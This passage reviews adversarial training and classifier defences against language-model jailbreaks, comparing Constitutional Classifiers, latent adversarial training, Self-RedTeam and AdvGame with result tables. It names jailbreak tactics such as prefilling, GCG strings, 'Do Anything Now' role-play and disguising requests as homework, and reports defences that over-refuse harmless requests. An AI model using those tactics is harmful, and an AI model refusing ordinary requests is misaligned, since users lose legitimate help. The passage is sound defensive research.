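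The guarantees are stronger than the accuracies that Ehrenberg and colleagues measured with imperfect attacks, but they come from much weaker networks. The uniformly trained network misclassified nearly a third of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, even though it had to resist only a quarter of the usual pixel change.

### A narrower loss or a narrower attacker

A cost matrix that measures harm to the defender differs from a table of the attacker's utilities, because an error can do great harm even if nobody wants to cause it. The two are easy to confuse. Zhang and Evans define the costs as harm to the defender, but they also justify ignoring some misclassifications because only certain errors are valuable to an attacker. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023), which extends their approach, explains a zero in the matrix as a sign that an attacker has no significant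 incentive to cause that error.

Suppose the cost matrix and the attacker's table both have a 1 for the same confusions and 0 for the rest. If an allowed change can produce one of these listed errors, the defender loses 1 under either description. If none can, a cost-matrix defender loses nothing. A defender facing the goal-directed attacker still loses 1 if the model gets the unaltered input wrong. Nobody caused that error, but it counts. So

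$$\ell(\theta)=c(\theta)+r(\theta),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss from the goal-directed attacker, $c$ is the worst-case loss counted with the cost matrix, and $r$ is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong by itself although no attack can produce a listed error. (This assumes, as before, that an attacker who can't succeed leaves the input alone.)

In an invented example, a defender tests each of three models on 100 stop signs. A model can read a sign as "stop", "yield" or "speed limit", and the only listed error is "speed limit".

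| Number of stop signs | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers can produce "speed limit" | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Stickers can't, but the model reads "yield" without any | 1 | 2 | 100 |
| Stickers can produce "yield", and the sign is in neither row above | 7 | 32 | 0 |
| **Errors under a loss-maximising attack** | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| **Errors under a goal-directed attack** | 13 | 8 | 100 |
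| **Errors counted with the cost matrix** | 12 | 6 | 0 |

Worst-case training selects model A, training against the attacker's actual goal selects model B, and training with the cost matrix selects model C, which reads every stop sign as "yield". Without model C, training with the cost matrix would select model B, as training against the attacker's goal does. In general, these two methods select the same model when $r$ is the same for every candidate, or varies too little to change their order.

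Zhang and Evans avoid model C because their objective includes the ordinary loss. If we count errors instead of smooth losses, give both terms equal weight, and assume that no model reads an unaltered stop sign as "speed limit", the objective totals 13, 8 and 100 for the three models, the same as the losses from the goal-directed attacker. But with $\alpha$ above about 16, model C again has the lowest total.

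A cost matrix also can't represent the fact that attackers leave some inputs alone. In the toy spam filter, a defender who counts only delivered spam will block every message. A defender who weights both kinds of error equally gets the worst-case threshold of 0, because the imagined attacker still pushes legitimate mail towards the spam folder. The right threshold for real spammers is −0.5, and to reach it the defender would have to pretend that blocking a legitimate message is only 37% as bad as delivering spam.

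The advantage of a cost matrix is that its guarantee, like the min-max value, holds whatever the attacker wants. The guarantee does not limit errors entered as zero, so those errors must be harmless to the defender. A defender who enters a zero for a harmful error because no attacker seems to want it is guessing about motives again, and can be harmed by a wrong guess in the same way.

### Good on average, acceptable always

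A system that writes text or takes actions can go wrong in too many ways to list in a table. In posts from 2018 and 2019, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a looser division for such systems. They should perform well on average and behave acceptably in every case. In symbols, the defender looks for

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]\quad\text{such that } f_\theta(x) \text{ is acceptable for every input } x.$$

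Avoiding only the errors that matter is a much weaker requirement than performing well in the worst case. Even if an attacker can turn a cat and a dog into the same picture, a classifier that may answer "unsure" can still behave acceptably. So can a medical assistant that declines to make a diagnosis from garbled notes. Christiano is mostly concerned with malign failures, in which a system uses its intelligence to do something actively bad. Incompetent answers lower average performance, but the system doesn't have to avoid all of them.

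The definition of acceptable behavior therefore has to be strict enough to rule out disasters, so that a system which always meets it and does well on average is good enough to use. It also has to be loose enough that meeting it doesn't make a hard task much harder. Forbidding every mistake would mean requiring worst-case performance again.

Nobody knows how to define which errors matter for a general-purpose system, and the line between malign and honest failures is sometimes unclear. Suppose a system slightly misjudges a person's preferences, then searches a vast number of plans for the one that best fits its guess. The original error was innocent, but the search may find a plan the person would hate. Christiano hopes that a capable overseer could recognise unacceptable outputs case by case, without a written rule.

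The defender would then have to find the inputs that cause the errors that matter. Christiano supposes, for illustration, that the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds to find. The 25th would take more than a year, and a system in wide use could run into failures that no tester had found. Adding a penalty for unacceptable behaviour to the ordinary training loss doesn't solve this. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* points out that the resulting guarantee is fairly weak, because it holds only on average and only if the system meets the same kinds of input in use as in training.

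### The injury classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried this division on a small scale in a project Christiano had suggested. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), one language model wrote the next sentence of a short story, and another, the classifier, tried to reject any sentence that introduced an injury. Performance was the quality of the accepted sentences, as judged by people. The only unacceptable result was an injury that the classifier let through.

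They could make the classifier extremely cautious. The final version rejected any sentence with an injury score above 0.18%, down from the 5% cut-off used when collecting attacks. On 100,033 new examples, it missed 2 of the 2,447 injuries. It also rejected 24.5% of harmless examples, but this hardly affected quality. People who compared filtered and unfiltered output preferred the filtered version 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss.

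The quality was high partly by design, because Ziegler and colleagues looked for the lowest threshold that kept this preference above 48%. They could set it surprisingly low, mainly because a story can continue in many ways, so the system can try again after a rejection. The classifier rejected 50% to 60% of the sentences it checked, so the system had to write about 2 to 2.5 sentences for each one it kept. Ziegler and colleagues doubt whether these strict thresholds would work as well for open-ended text in general. Such thresholds would certainly work less well for a user who asks one specific question, because an answer to a different question wouldn't help.

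The threshold also did more for ordinary reliability than the adversarial training did. At similarly strict thresholds, the classifier missed 2 of the 2,447 injuries both before and after adversarial training. The training did help against people trying to fool the classifier. They needed 26 minutes to find a failure with a special editing tool, up from 13, and 44 minutes without it, up from 20. For this comparison, they had to get past only the looser 5% threshold.

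In its 2022 retrospective, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Redwood says it had hoped to build a system that never produced an injury, as far as anyone could tell, but fell short. Even the definition of "injury" was hard to apply. Ziegler and colleagues told their labellers what counted, trained the classifier to treat "unsure" as an injury, and used a third person to settle disagreements in the test set. In one of the failures they found, a character who has just died sees her father smiling at her in the afterlife. The sentence counts as an injury because it implies he is dead too.

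### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, uses a similar defence for a short list of severe harms. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics in plain language. A language model uses this list to write training examples for two classifiers. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as it is being written and can stop it partway.

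The prototype was meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards on nearly all questions in a field. None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

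Narrowing the loss to a few harms therefore doesn't prevent over-refusal by itself. A classifier can still avoid the listed errors by refusing too much, so the defender has to count refusals as well. Sharma and colleagues greatly expanded the list of permitted topics, varied the training examples more and reset the thresholds. With the prototype's forbidden topics, their improved method wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

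The main test of this method used classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. The success rate of automated jailbreaks, including some kinds absent from the training data, fell from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. The rise in refusals was more noticeable for chemistry questions, so the average understates the nuisance to chemists. Anthropic later reported that a bug bounty that paid people to break the first generation of classifiers had produced one universal jailbreak.

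The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), uses much less compute. It replaces the two classifiers with one that evaluates the request and the answer together, since an answer about "food flavorings" looks harmless unless the request shows that the phrase stands for chemical reagents. It then adds a first check that takes little compute, so that the classifier runs only on suspicious exchanges. In the final version, this check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the guarded model computes anyway.

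In the next table, a jailbreak is serious if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Share of traffic refused | Added computing, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier for both | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
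| The same with a cheap first check | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Final version with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

According to Anthropic, the final version adds about 1% to the cost of running a model and refuses 0.05% of traffic, 87% less than the original's 0.38%. The new design accounts for only a small part of that drop, because the older design refused just 0.073% of traffic when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it for their own tests.

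The gain in robustness is also less certain than it appears from the rates. If the final version were no better than the rebuilt older design, testers would have found between three and four serious jailbreaks on average in 198,000 attempts, with roughly a 12% chance of finding at most one. The systems also guarded different models, and the payments and test questions changed. No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the version in the third row, but expert testers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

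The constitution narrows the loss, but focusing on universal jailbreaks assumes a particular kind of attacker. Sharma and colleagues worry mainly about someone without expertise, who needs detailed and reliable answers to nearly every question in a long process. If each step independently has a 60% chance of yielding a sufficiently detailed answer, the chance of getting through ten steps is only 0.6%. Some disguises also make the answers worse. Two attacks that hid requests and answers from the older classifiers lowered a Claude model's score on a set of hard science questions from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%. None of this gives much protection against an expert who needs only one missing answer, and the testers did extract some harmful information from the prototype.

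## Do language models resist jailbreaks better when trained against attackers with specific goals?

Language models probably resist jailbreaks better when trained against attackers with specific goals, although the best evidence is a single comparison on a small model. Constitutional Classifiers screen for jailbreaks from outside the model, but developers can also train the model itself against simulated attackers, whose goals they must choose. An attacker that accepts any failure can succeed by making the model write nonsense, and a model trained against it may learn little about refusing someone who wants a recipe for poison.

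### Attacking activations instead of text

Adversarial training needs new attacks for every batch of examples, and attacks on text take a long time to find. Words can't be changed by small amounts, as a pixel's brightness can, so the attacker has to try many substitutions. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports that R2D2, which searches for such attacks during training, used 6,558 times as much computation as ordinary refusal training.

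Latent adversarial training attacks the model's activations instead. These are the lists of numbers that a network passes from layer to layer as it processes a prompt. Let $f_\theta$ turn a prompt $x$ into activations, and let $g_\theta$ turn activations into probabilities for possible answers. The attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the activations, and the defender trains the model to give the right answer $y$ anyway:

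$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

Because activations are numbers, the attacker can find $\delta$ by projected gradient descent, as it does for pixels. The perturbation set contains every $\delta$ whose total size is at most $\varepsilon$. Sheshadri and colleagues usually attack four evenly spaced layers, and only at the prompt's word positions. Their full method needed nine times as much compute as refusal training.

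Training can perturb a model's activations in the hope that they represent concepts rather than exact wording, so that one change can stand in for many differently worded jailbreaks. But the changes allowed in training could include some that no typed prompt can produce.

### Preventing a refusal or getting a harmful answer

Casper and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used an untargeted attacker, which pushes the model away from the right answer:

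$$\delta=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big).$$

Casper and colleagues wanted to prevent failures that nobody had foreseen. Developers can't search all possible inputs, and ordinary adversarial training often doesn't fix failures that differ from the attacks it uses. With an untargeted attacker, developers can train a model without first listing what could go wrong.

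In tests on images and text, the method improved robustness to new kinds of attack. It also helped remove backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model behave harmfully. But it was less predictable than ordinary adversarial training, and some settings entrenched the backdoors. Casper and colleagues didn't test it against jailbreaks. They suggested training against targeted attackers to prevent specific failures that a developer can foresee.

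Sheshadri and colleagues, who include Casper, then built such an attacker. It pulls the model towards a chosen harmful answer $\tilde y$:

$$\delta=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big).$$

Ehrenberg and colleagues made the same change for image classifiers when they replaced the true label with the attacker's target. For jailbreaks, each training example consists of a harmful request, a refusal $y$ and a harmful answer $\tilde y$. The attacker minimises

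$$-\log P(\tilde y\mid x,\delta)-\log\big(1-P(y\mid x,\delta)\big).$$

The first term makes the harmful answer more likely, and the second makes the refusal less likely, so the attacker keeps part of the untargeted goal. The defender minimises the same expression with $y$ and $\tilde y$ swapped, and also trains on harmless conversations that are not attacked.

An invented example shows how the two attackers can disagree. Suppose two allowed changes have these effects on a model that gets a request for a poison recipe:

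| | Refusal | Recipe | Nonsense | Untargeted attacker's score, $-\log P(\text{refusal})$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change A | 1% | 1% | 98% | 4.6 |
| Change B | 10% | 90% | 0% | 2.3 |

The untargeted attacker chooses change A because it makes the refusal least likely. The defender then trains the model to refuse instead of writing nonsense, but never trains it on change B, the dangerous change that the targeted attacker chooses.

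A large enough change to the activations can probably make any model write nonsense, so the worst-case loss stays high and the attacker keeps choosing change A. The simulated car had a similar problem when its adversary learned to block the road. The min-max guarantee covers all attackers, so the model would also resist change B if training could make refusal likely under every allowed change. But while the worst-case loss stays high, the guarantee is very weak.

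### Results against jailbreaks

Sheshadri and colleagues tested their method on Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. The first six rows of the table give attack success rates.

| Test | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR, in which another model rewrites the request | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
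| Prefilling, in which the attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt, a search for a string to add to the request | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG, a stronger search of the same kind | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| GCG with many examples of harmful answers | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| **Harmless requests answered** | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| **MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge** | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

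Training with attacks lowered every attack success rate that was still above zero after refusal training. The model still answered nearly all harmless requests, and its score on the knowledge test fell by about two and a half points.

This table alone doesn't show that the latent attacks caused the improvement, because the last column also includes attacks on the model's embeddings, the numbers that represent each word before the first layer. On the older Llama2-7B-chat, training against embedding attacks alone reduced all six success rates to 4.3% or less, which left little for latent attacks to improve.

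The success rates also depend on the grader, another language model that decides whether an answer is harmful. Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the answers counted as successes weren't harmful. With a different grader, PAIR's success rate against the original Llama3-8B was 54.0% instead of 8.9%, though the methods ranked similarly.

To test whether the attacker's goal mattered, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the targeted attacker with an untargeted one that only tried to prevent the refusal. The resulting model was about as robust as the model trained with targeted attacks, or slightly less, under most attacks, but much less robust under prefilling and GCG. It kept more general ability than the targeted-attack model, but less than a model with refusal training alone.

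This is nearly the opposite of the result for image classifiers, where training against a loss-maximising attacker sometimes reduced clean accuracy to prevent errors that no attacker wanted. Training the language model against an untargeted attacker harmed its general ability less than training against a targeted one, but left it easier to jailbreak. So training against the wrong attacker can make a defence too weak as well as too cautious.

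The example with nonsense suggests a reason, but Sheshadri and colleagues didn't test it. Prefilling and GCG push the model towards the opening words of a compliant answer, and an attacker that only prevents refusals may seldom produce those words in training. This doesn't explain why the untargeted model wasn't much worse against AutoPrompt, which works in much the same way as GCG.

### A rough idea of the goal

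The defender doesn't have to describe the attacker's goal exactly. Sheshadri and colleagues also tried to remove five backdoors from language models without knowing the triggers or having examples of the answers the triggers produced. They used a separate collection of harmful text as the attacker's target.

A model trained to tell safe answers from unsafe ones scored the responses, giving safer answers higher scores. For one backdoor, answers to prompts containing the trigger scored −12.9 before training. Training the language model to prefer harmless answers raised this to only −8.7, while adding targeted latent attacks to this training raised it to 2.7. Scores for prompts without the trigger were almost the same with the latent attacks (4.3) as without them (4.4).

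In this experiment, the defender had a rough idea of what the attacker wanted but didn't know how the attacker would get it. Developers of language models are often in this position, since they can collect examples of harmful text much more easily than they can list every future jailbreak.

The method doesn't protect equally well against all attackers with this goal. Sheshadri and colleagues could still jailbreak their Llama3-8B model by presenting a question about an improvised weapon as history homework. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) studies a different attack, in which someone with a copy of the model deletes the pattern of activations it uses to refuse. Latent adversarial training concentrated this pattern in fewer directions. That made the model somewhat more robust against attackers who worked out the pattern from a different model, but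 more vulnerable to those who worked it out from the model itself.

### A model that attacks itself

Other developers use a language model to write the attacks, so a real attacker could type them. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), one model is both attacker and defender. The method, Self-RedTeam, first gives the model a plain harmful or harmless request. The model rewrites a harmful request to hide its purpose, or a harmless one to make it look dangerous, and then answers the new version as the defender. Training then rewards each role for its result.

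In self-play, a model plays both attacker and defender, so the attacker has to keep finding new tricks as the defender learns. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a defender that didn't change, it settled on a few patterns, such as presenting requests as part of a social media campaign. Attacks from self-play were 17.8% more varied, measured by similarity in meaning.

In theory the game is zero-sum. If $r$ is the score that a judge gives to an answer, the two roles solve

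$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(y_A,y_D)\big],$$

where $\pi_A$ writes the prompt $y_A$ and $\pi_D$ writes the answer $y_D$. The score runs from −1 to 1, harmful answers score below 0, and a plain refusal scores exactly 0. Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender gives a safe answer to every possible prompt.

At equilibrium, no prompt can make the defender give a harmful answer, for the same reason that other min-max guarantees hold. The defender can always score 0 by refusing everything, so it must score at least 0 at equilibrium. If some prompt produced a harmful answer, the attacker would send only that prompt, and the defender would score less than 0.

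The theorem doesn't rule out a defender that refuses everything. Suppose refusal is the best possible answer to some harmful request. If the attacker always sends that request and the defender refuses every request, neither can do better by changing its strategy, so this is an equilibrium and satisfies the theorem even though the model is useless.

Liu and colleagues therefore include harmless requests in training and penalise the defender for refusing them. The attacker gains from those refusals, so it has a reason to provoke them. Attackers who want a model to stop working also provoke refusals in assistants that read web pages. Training against such an attacker should make the defender less likely to refuse a harmless request just because it looks suspicious.

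### When nonsense counts as a win

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* introduces AdvGame, a method that uses separate models as attacker and defender. Paulus and colleagues argue that a model able to write harmful attacks can't be safe as a defender. A safety-trained model may also fail as an attacker. The Llama they used refused to write attacks, so they had to give that role to a copy with its refusals removed.

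Paulus and colleagues also object to the zero-sum goal, where the attacker's reward is the opposite of the defender's. In AdvGame, the defender should answer harmless requests helpfully and deflect harmful ones by steering the user towards related but safe information. A zero-sum attacker could win by making the defender write gibberish, which neither helps nor deflects. The researchers say this would make the attacker's task too easy, and that the defender wouldn't become robust.

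They therefore swap the rewards. Let $C(y)$ measure how well an answer complies with the original request, and $D(y)$ how well it deflects.

| Original request | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward if zero-sum | Attacker's reward after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | $D(y)$ | $-D(y)$ | $C(y)$ |
| Harmless | $C(y)$ | $-C(y)$ | $D(y)$ |

After the swap, the attacker gains only if the defender treats a harmful request as harmless or a harmless one as harmful. Gibberish has low $C$ and low $D$, so it is bad for both sides.

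If every answer either complied or deflected, $C(y)+D(y)$ would be constant. The swapped game would then be equivalent to a zero-sum game, and the attacker would behave just as it does with the inverted reward. The swap therefore matters only because some answers, such as gibberish, do neither.

One round of training goes as follows:

1. The attacker writes two new versions of the original request.
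2. A judge rejects any version that changes the request's meaning.
3. The defender writes two answers to each remaining version, without seeing the original.
4. The judge picks the better answer to each version by the defender's standard.
5. The judge compares those winning answers by the attacker's standard, which decides which version of the request was the better attack.
6. Both models learn to make their winning texts more likely and their losing texts less likely.

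If only one version keeps the original meaning, it wins automatically. For the defender, let $s(y)$ be the amount by which training has raised the logarithm of an answer's probability. The loss in the last step is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w)-s(y_l)\,]\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the winning answer, $y_l$ is the losing one, $\beta$ is a positive constant, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the losing answer to the winning one, relative to where it started.

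The objection about gibberish is right for AdvGame's own judge. Its scale for deflection gives the lowest scores both to unreadable answers and to answers that comply fully, so an attacker with the inverted reward would be almost equally happy with either. But the objection doesn't fit Self-RedTeam nearly as well. Liu and colleagues' rules score an answer on two questions, whether it is harmful and whether it is a refusal. If each is worth 1 point, and gibberish counts as neither harmful nor a refusal, the Self-RedTeam attacker gets:

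| Answer | To a harmful request | To a harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Complies | 2 | −2 |
| Refuses | −2 | 0 |
| Gibberish | 0 | −2 |

For a harmful request, the attacker would much rather have a harmful answer than gibberish. For a harmless request, gibberish is as bad for the attacker as a helpful answer. So a zero-sum attacker doesn't have to want gibberish. It depends on which errors the defender counts, and Self-RedTeam's rules already give the attacker nearly the same goal as AdvGame's swap. (Both methods add smaller rewards, such as one for using the right format, so neither game is exactly zero-sum in practice.)

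### Safety and usefulness on two models

Paulus and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama3.1-8B. The table shows results for their main version of AdvGame. For Self-RedTeam, the Qwen results are for the model that Liu and colleagues released. Paulus and colleagues trained the Llama version themselves.

| Test | Qwen, original | Qwen, Self-RedTeam | Qwen, AdvGame | Llama, original | Llama, Self-RedTeam | Llama, AdvGame |
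|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack success rate** | | | | | | |
| HarmBench, ready-made jailbreaks | 31.6% | 16.8% | 4.7% | 25.0% | 14.9% | 7.4% |
| WildJailbreak, harmful requests | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% | 58.6% | 11.5% | 6.4% |
| "Do Anything Now" prompts | 36.3% | 36.3% | 10.3% | 49.3% | 32.3% | 42.0% |
| **Harmless requests answered** | | | | | | |
| WildJailbreak, disguised as jailbreaks | 100.0% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 98.8% | 72.8% | 69.9% |
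| XSTest, with alarming words | 82.4% | 82.8% | 81.2% | 84.4% | 75.6% | 88.0% |
| **Usefulness** | | | | | | |
| MMLU | 71.8 | 71.9 | 71.8 | 69.3 | 64.8 | 69.1 |
| Arena-Hard, difficult user requests | 55.5 | 52.2 | 61.3 | 33.6 | 13.6 | 41.0 |

On Qwen, AdvGame reduced all three attack success rates by more than two thirds, and the model stayed about as useful as before. On Llama, it prevented most of the HarmBench and WildJailbreak attacks but did little against "Do Anything Now" prompts, which ask the model to play a character without rules. Self-RedTeam did better against those prompts.

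The HarmBench jailbreaks in the table were written in advance, so Paulus and colleagues also ran attacks that adapt to each model. PAIR succeeded against Qwen 37.2% of the time after Self-RedTeam training and 7.2% after AdvGame training. GCG succeeded 23.4% and 25.3% of the time, respectively, so AdvGame had no advantage against it. GCG adds unreadable strings to a request, while AdvGame's attacker writes only ordinary language. AdvGame helped against the kind of attack used in its training, but much less against a different method with the same goal.

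### How much of the gain comes from the goal?

AdvGame differs from Self-RedTeam in several ways, so its better results don't show that the attacker's goal matters. The closest version to Self-RedTeam is AdvGame-GRPO, which learns from numerical scores instead of comparisons between answers. It still has both the swapped reward and the separate attacker. Attack success rates for different versions on Qwen were:

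| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | "Do Anything Now" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |
| AdvGame-GRPO | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| AdvGame, main version | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Main version, attacker doesn't learn to jailbreak | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Main version, judge scores answers one at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| Main version, without averaging | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

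The change from Self-RedTeam to AdvGame-GRPO accounts for about a sixth of the main version's lead on both HarmBench and "Do Anything Now" prompts, and nearly three fifths on WildJailbreak. That change includes the new goal, the separate attacker and any other differences in training, so it is unclear how much the goal alone contributes.

Learning from comparisons and averaging each made a large difference. Averaging means generating the training texts with a running average of recent versions of each model. Without it, AdvGame did worse than Self-RedTeam on two of the three tests even though its attacker still had the swapped reward, so a well-chosen goal isn't enough if training is unstable.

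The attacker in the fourth row learned only to write its attacks in the right format, and its jailbreaks didn't get better during training. Surprisingly, the defender trained against it still did almost as well on HarmBench as the main version, and kept most of the improvement on WildJailbreak. The swapped reward can't have contributed much to these results. But the attacker's instructions were still to get answers to harmful requests and refusals of harmless ones, so it had a specific goal even though it didn't learn to pursue it better.

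The results differ on Llama. Attacks on HarmBench succeeded 1.7% of the time against AdvGame-GRPO and 14.9% of the time against Self-RedTeam, but AdvGame-GRPO answered only 45.6% of the harmless requests disguised as jailbreaks, while Self-RedTeam answered 72.8%. Much of AdvGame-GRPO's extra safety may therefore have come from refusing more requests, whether harmful or harmless.

None of the published tests changes only the attacker's goal. An experimenter could do this by training AdvGame once with the swapped reward and once with the inverted one, keeping everything else the same. If the inverted version produced a lot of gibberish and a weak defender, Paulus and colleagues would be right. Until someone runs that experiment, the untargeted comparison by Sheshadri and colleagues is better evidence that the goal matters.

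### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal is the language-model counterpart of lost clean accuracy. How large it looks depends heavily on which harmless requests a developer tests. Sheshadri and colleagues' Llama3-8B answered 99.8% of harmless requests in their own test, which counted an answer as a refusal only if it contained certain phrases. When Paulus and colleagues tested the released model on more difficult requests, it answered far fewer. They also tested two other defences:

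| Defence | Attack success on HarmBench | Harmless requests disguised as jailbreaks, answered | Harmless requests with alarming words, answered | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LifelongSA | 1.3% | 11.2% | 59.2% | 4.4 |
| Circuit breakers | 7.3% | 48.4% | 82.4% | 22.1 |
| Targeted latent adversarial training | 7.0% | 68.0% | 62.0% | 20.7 |
| AdvGame | 7.4% | 69.9% | 88.0% | 41.0 |

LifelongSA (2025) trains an attacker and a defender in turns. It was the safest of the four defences on HarmBench, but it refused almost nine in ten harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks. Circuit breakers (2024) disrupt a model's activations when it begins to produce harmful text. The other three defences had nearly the same attack success rate on HarmBench, yet they answered between 48% and 70% of the harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks. A low attack success rate therefore doesn't show how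 cautious a model has become.

The comparison isn't exact, because AdvGame started from Llama3.1-8B and the others from the slightly older Llama3-8B. The model with latent adversarial training also scored only 15.4 on a set of hard reasoning problems where the other three scored at least 66. A gap that large could come from badly formatted answers rather than a loss of ability.

The training methods suggest why a model might refuse harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as XSTest's request for instructions on how to kill a Linux process (close a program). In latent adversarial training, the attacker changes the model's activations only on harmful requests. The model learns to refuse those requests despite the changes, but never practises answering a harmless request under attack. AdvGame's attacker also tries to make the model refuse harmless requests, and the AdvGame model answered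 a share of XSTest requests 26 percentage points higher than the model from latent adversarial training. But the two models answered almost the same share of harmless requests disguised as jailbreaks.

AdvGame should also have handled harmless requests that look like jailbreaks well, since its attacker is supposed to produce them. But the share its Llama model answered fell from 98.8% to 69.9%, while Qwen's fell only from 100.0% to 94.4%. Paulus and colleagues blame the Llama attacker, which they think was too weak to write convincing requests of this kind. Self-RedTeam shows a similar gap between Llama and Qwen, which supports this explanation. But other versions of AdvGame on the same Llama model answered from 45.6% to 78.8%, so the learning method matters as well. Paulus and colleagues suggest adding more such requests to the training data, but they haven't tested the effect.

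All of the models tested are small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and none is current. The Llama and Qwen models date from 2023 and 2024. If Paulus and colleagues are right that a stronger attacker reduces over-refusal, larger models might lose less usefulness from this kind of training. But a stronger attacker would also find more successful jailbreaks, and nobody has shown that the defender would learn to resist them.
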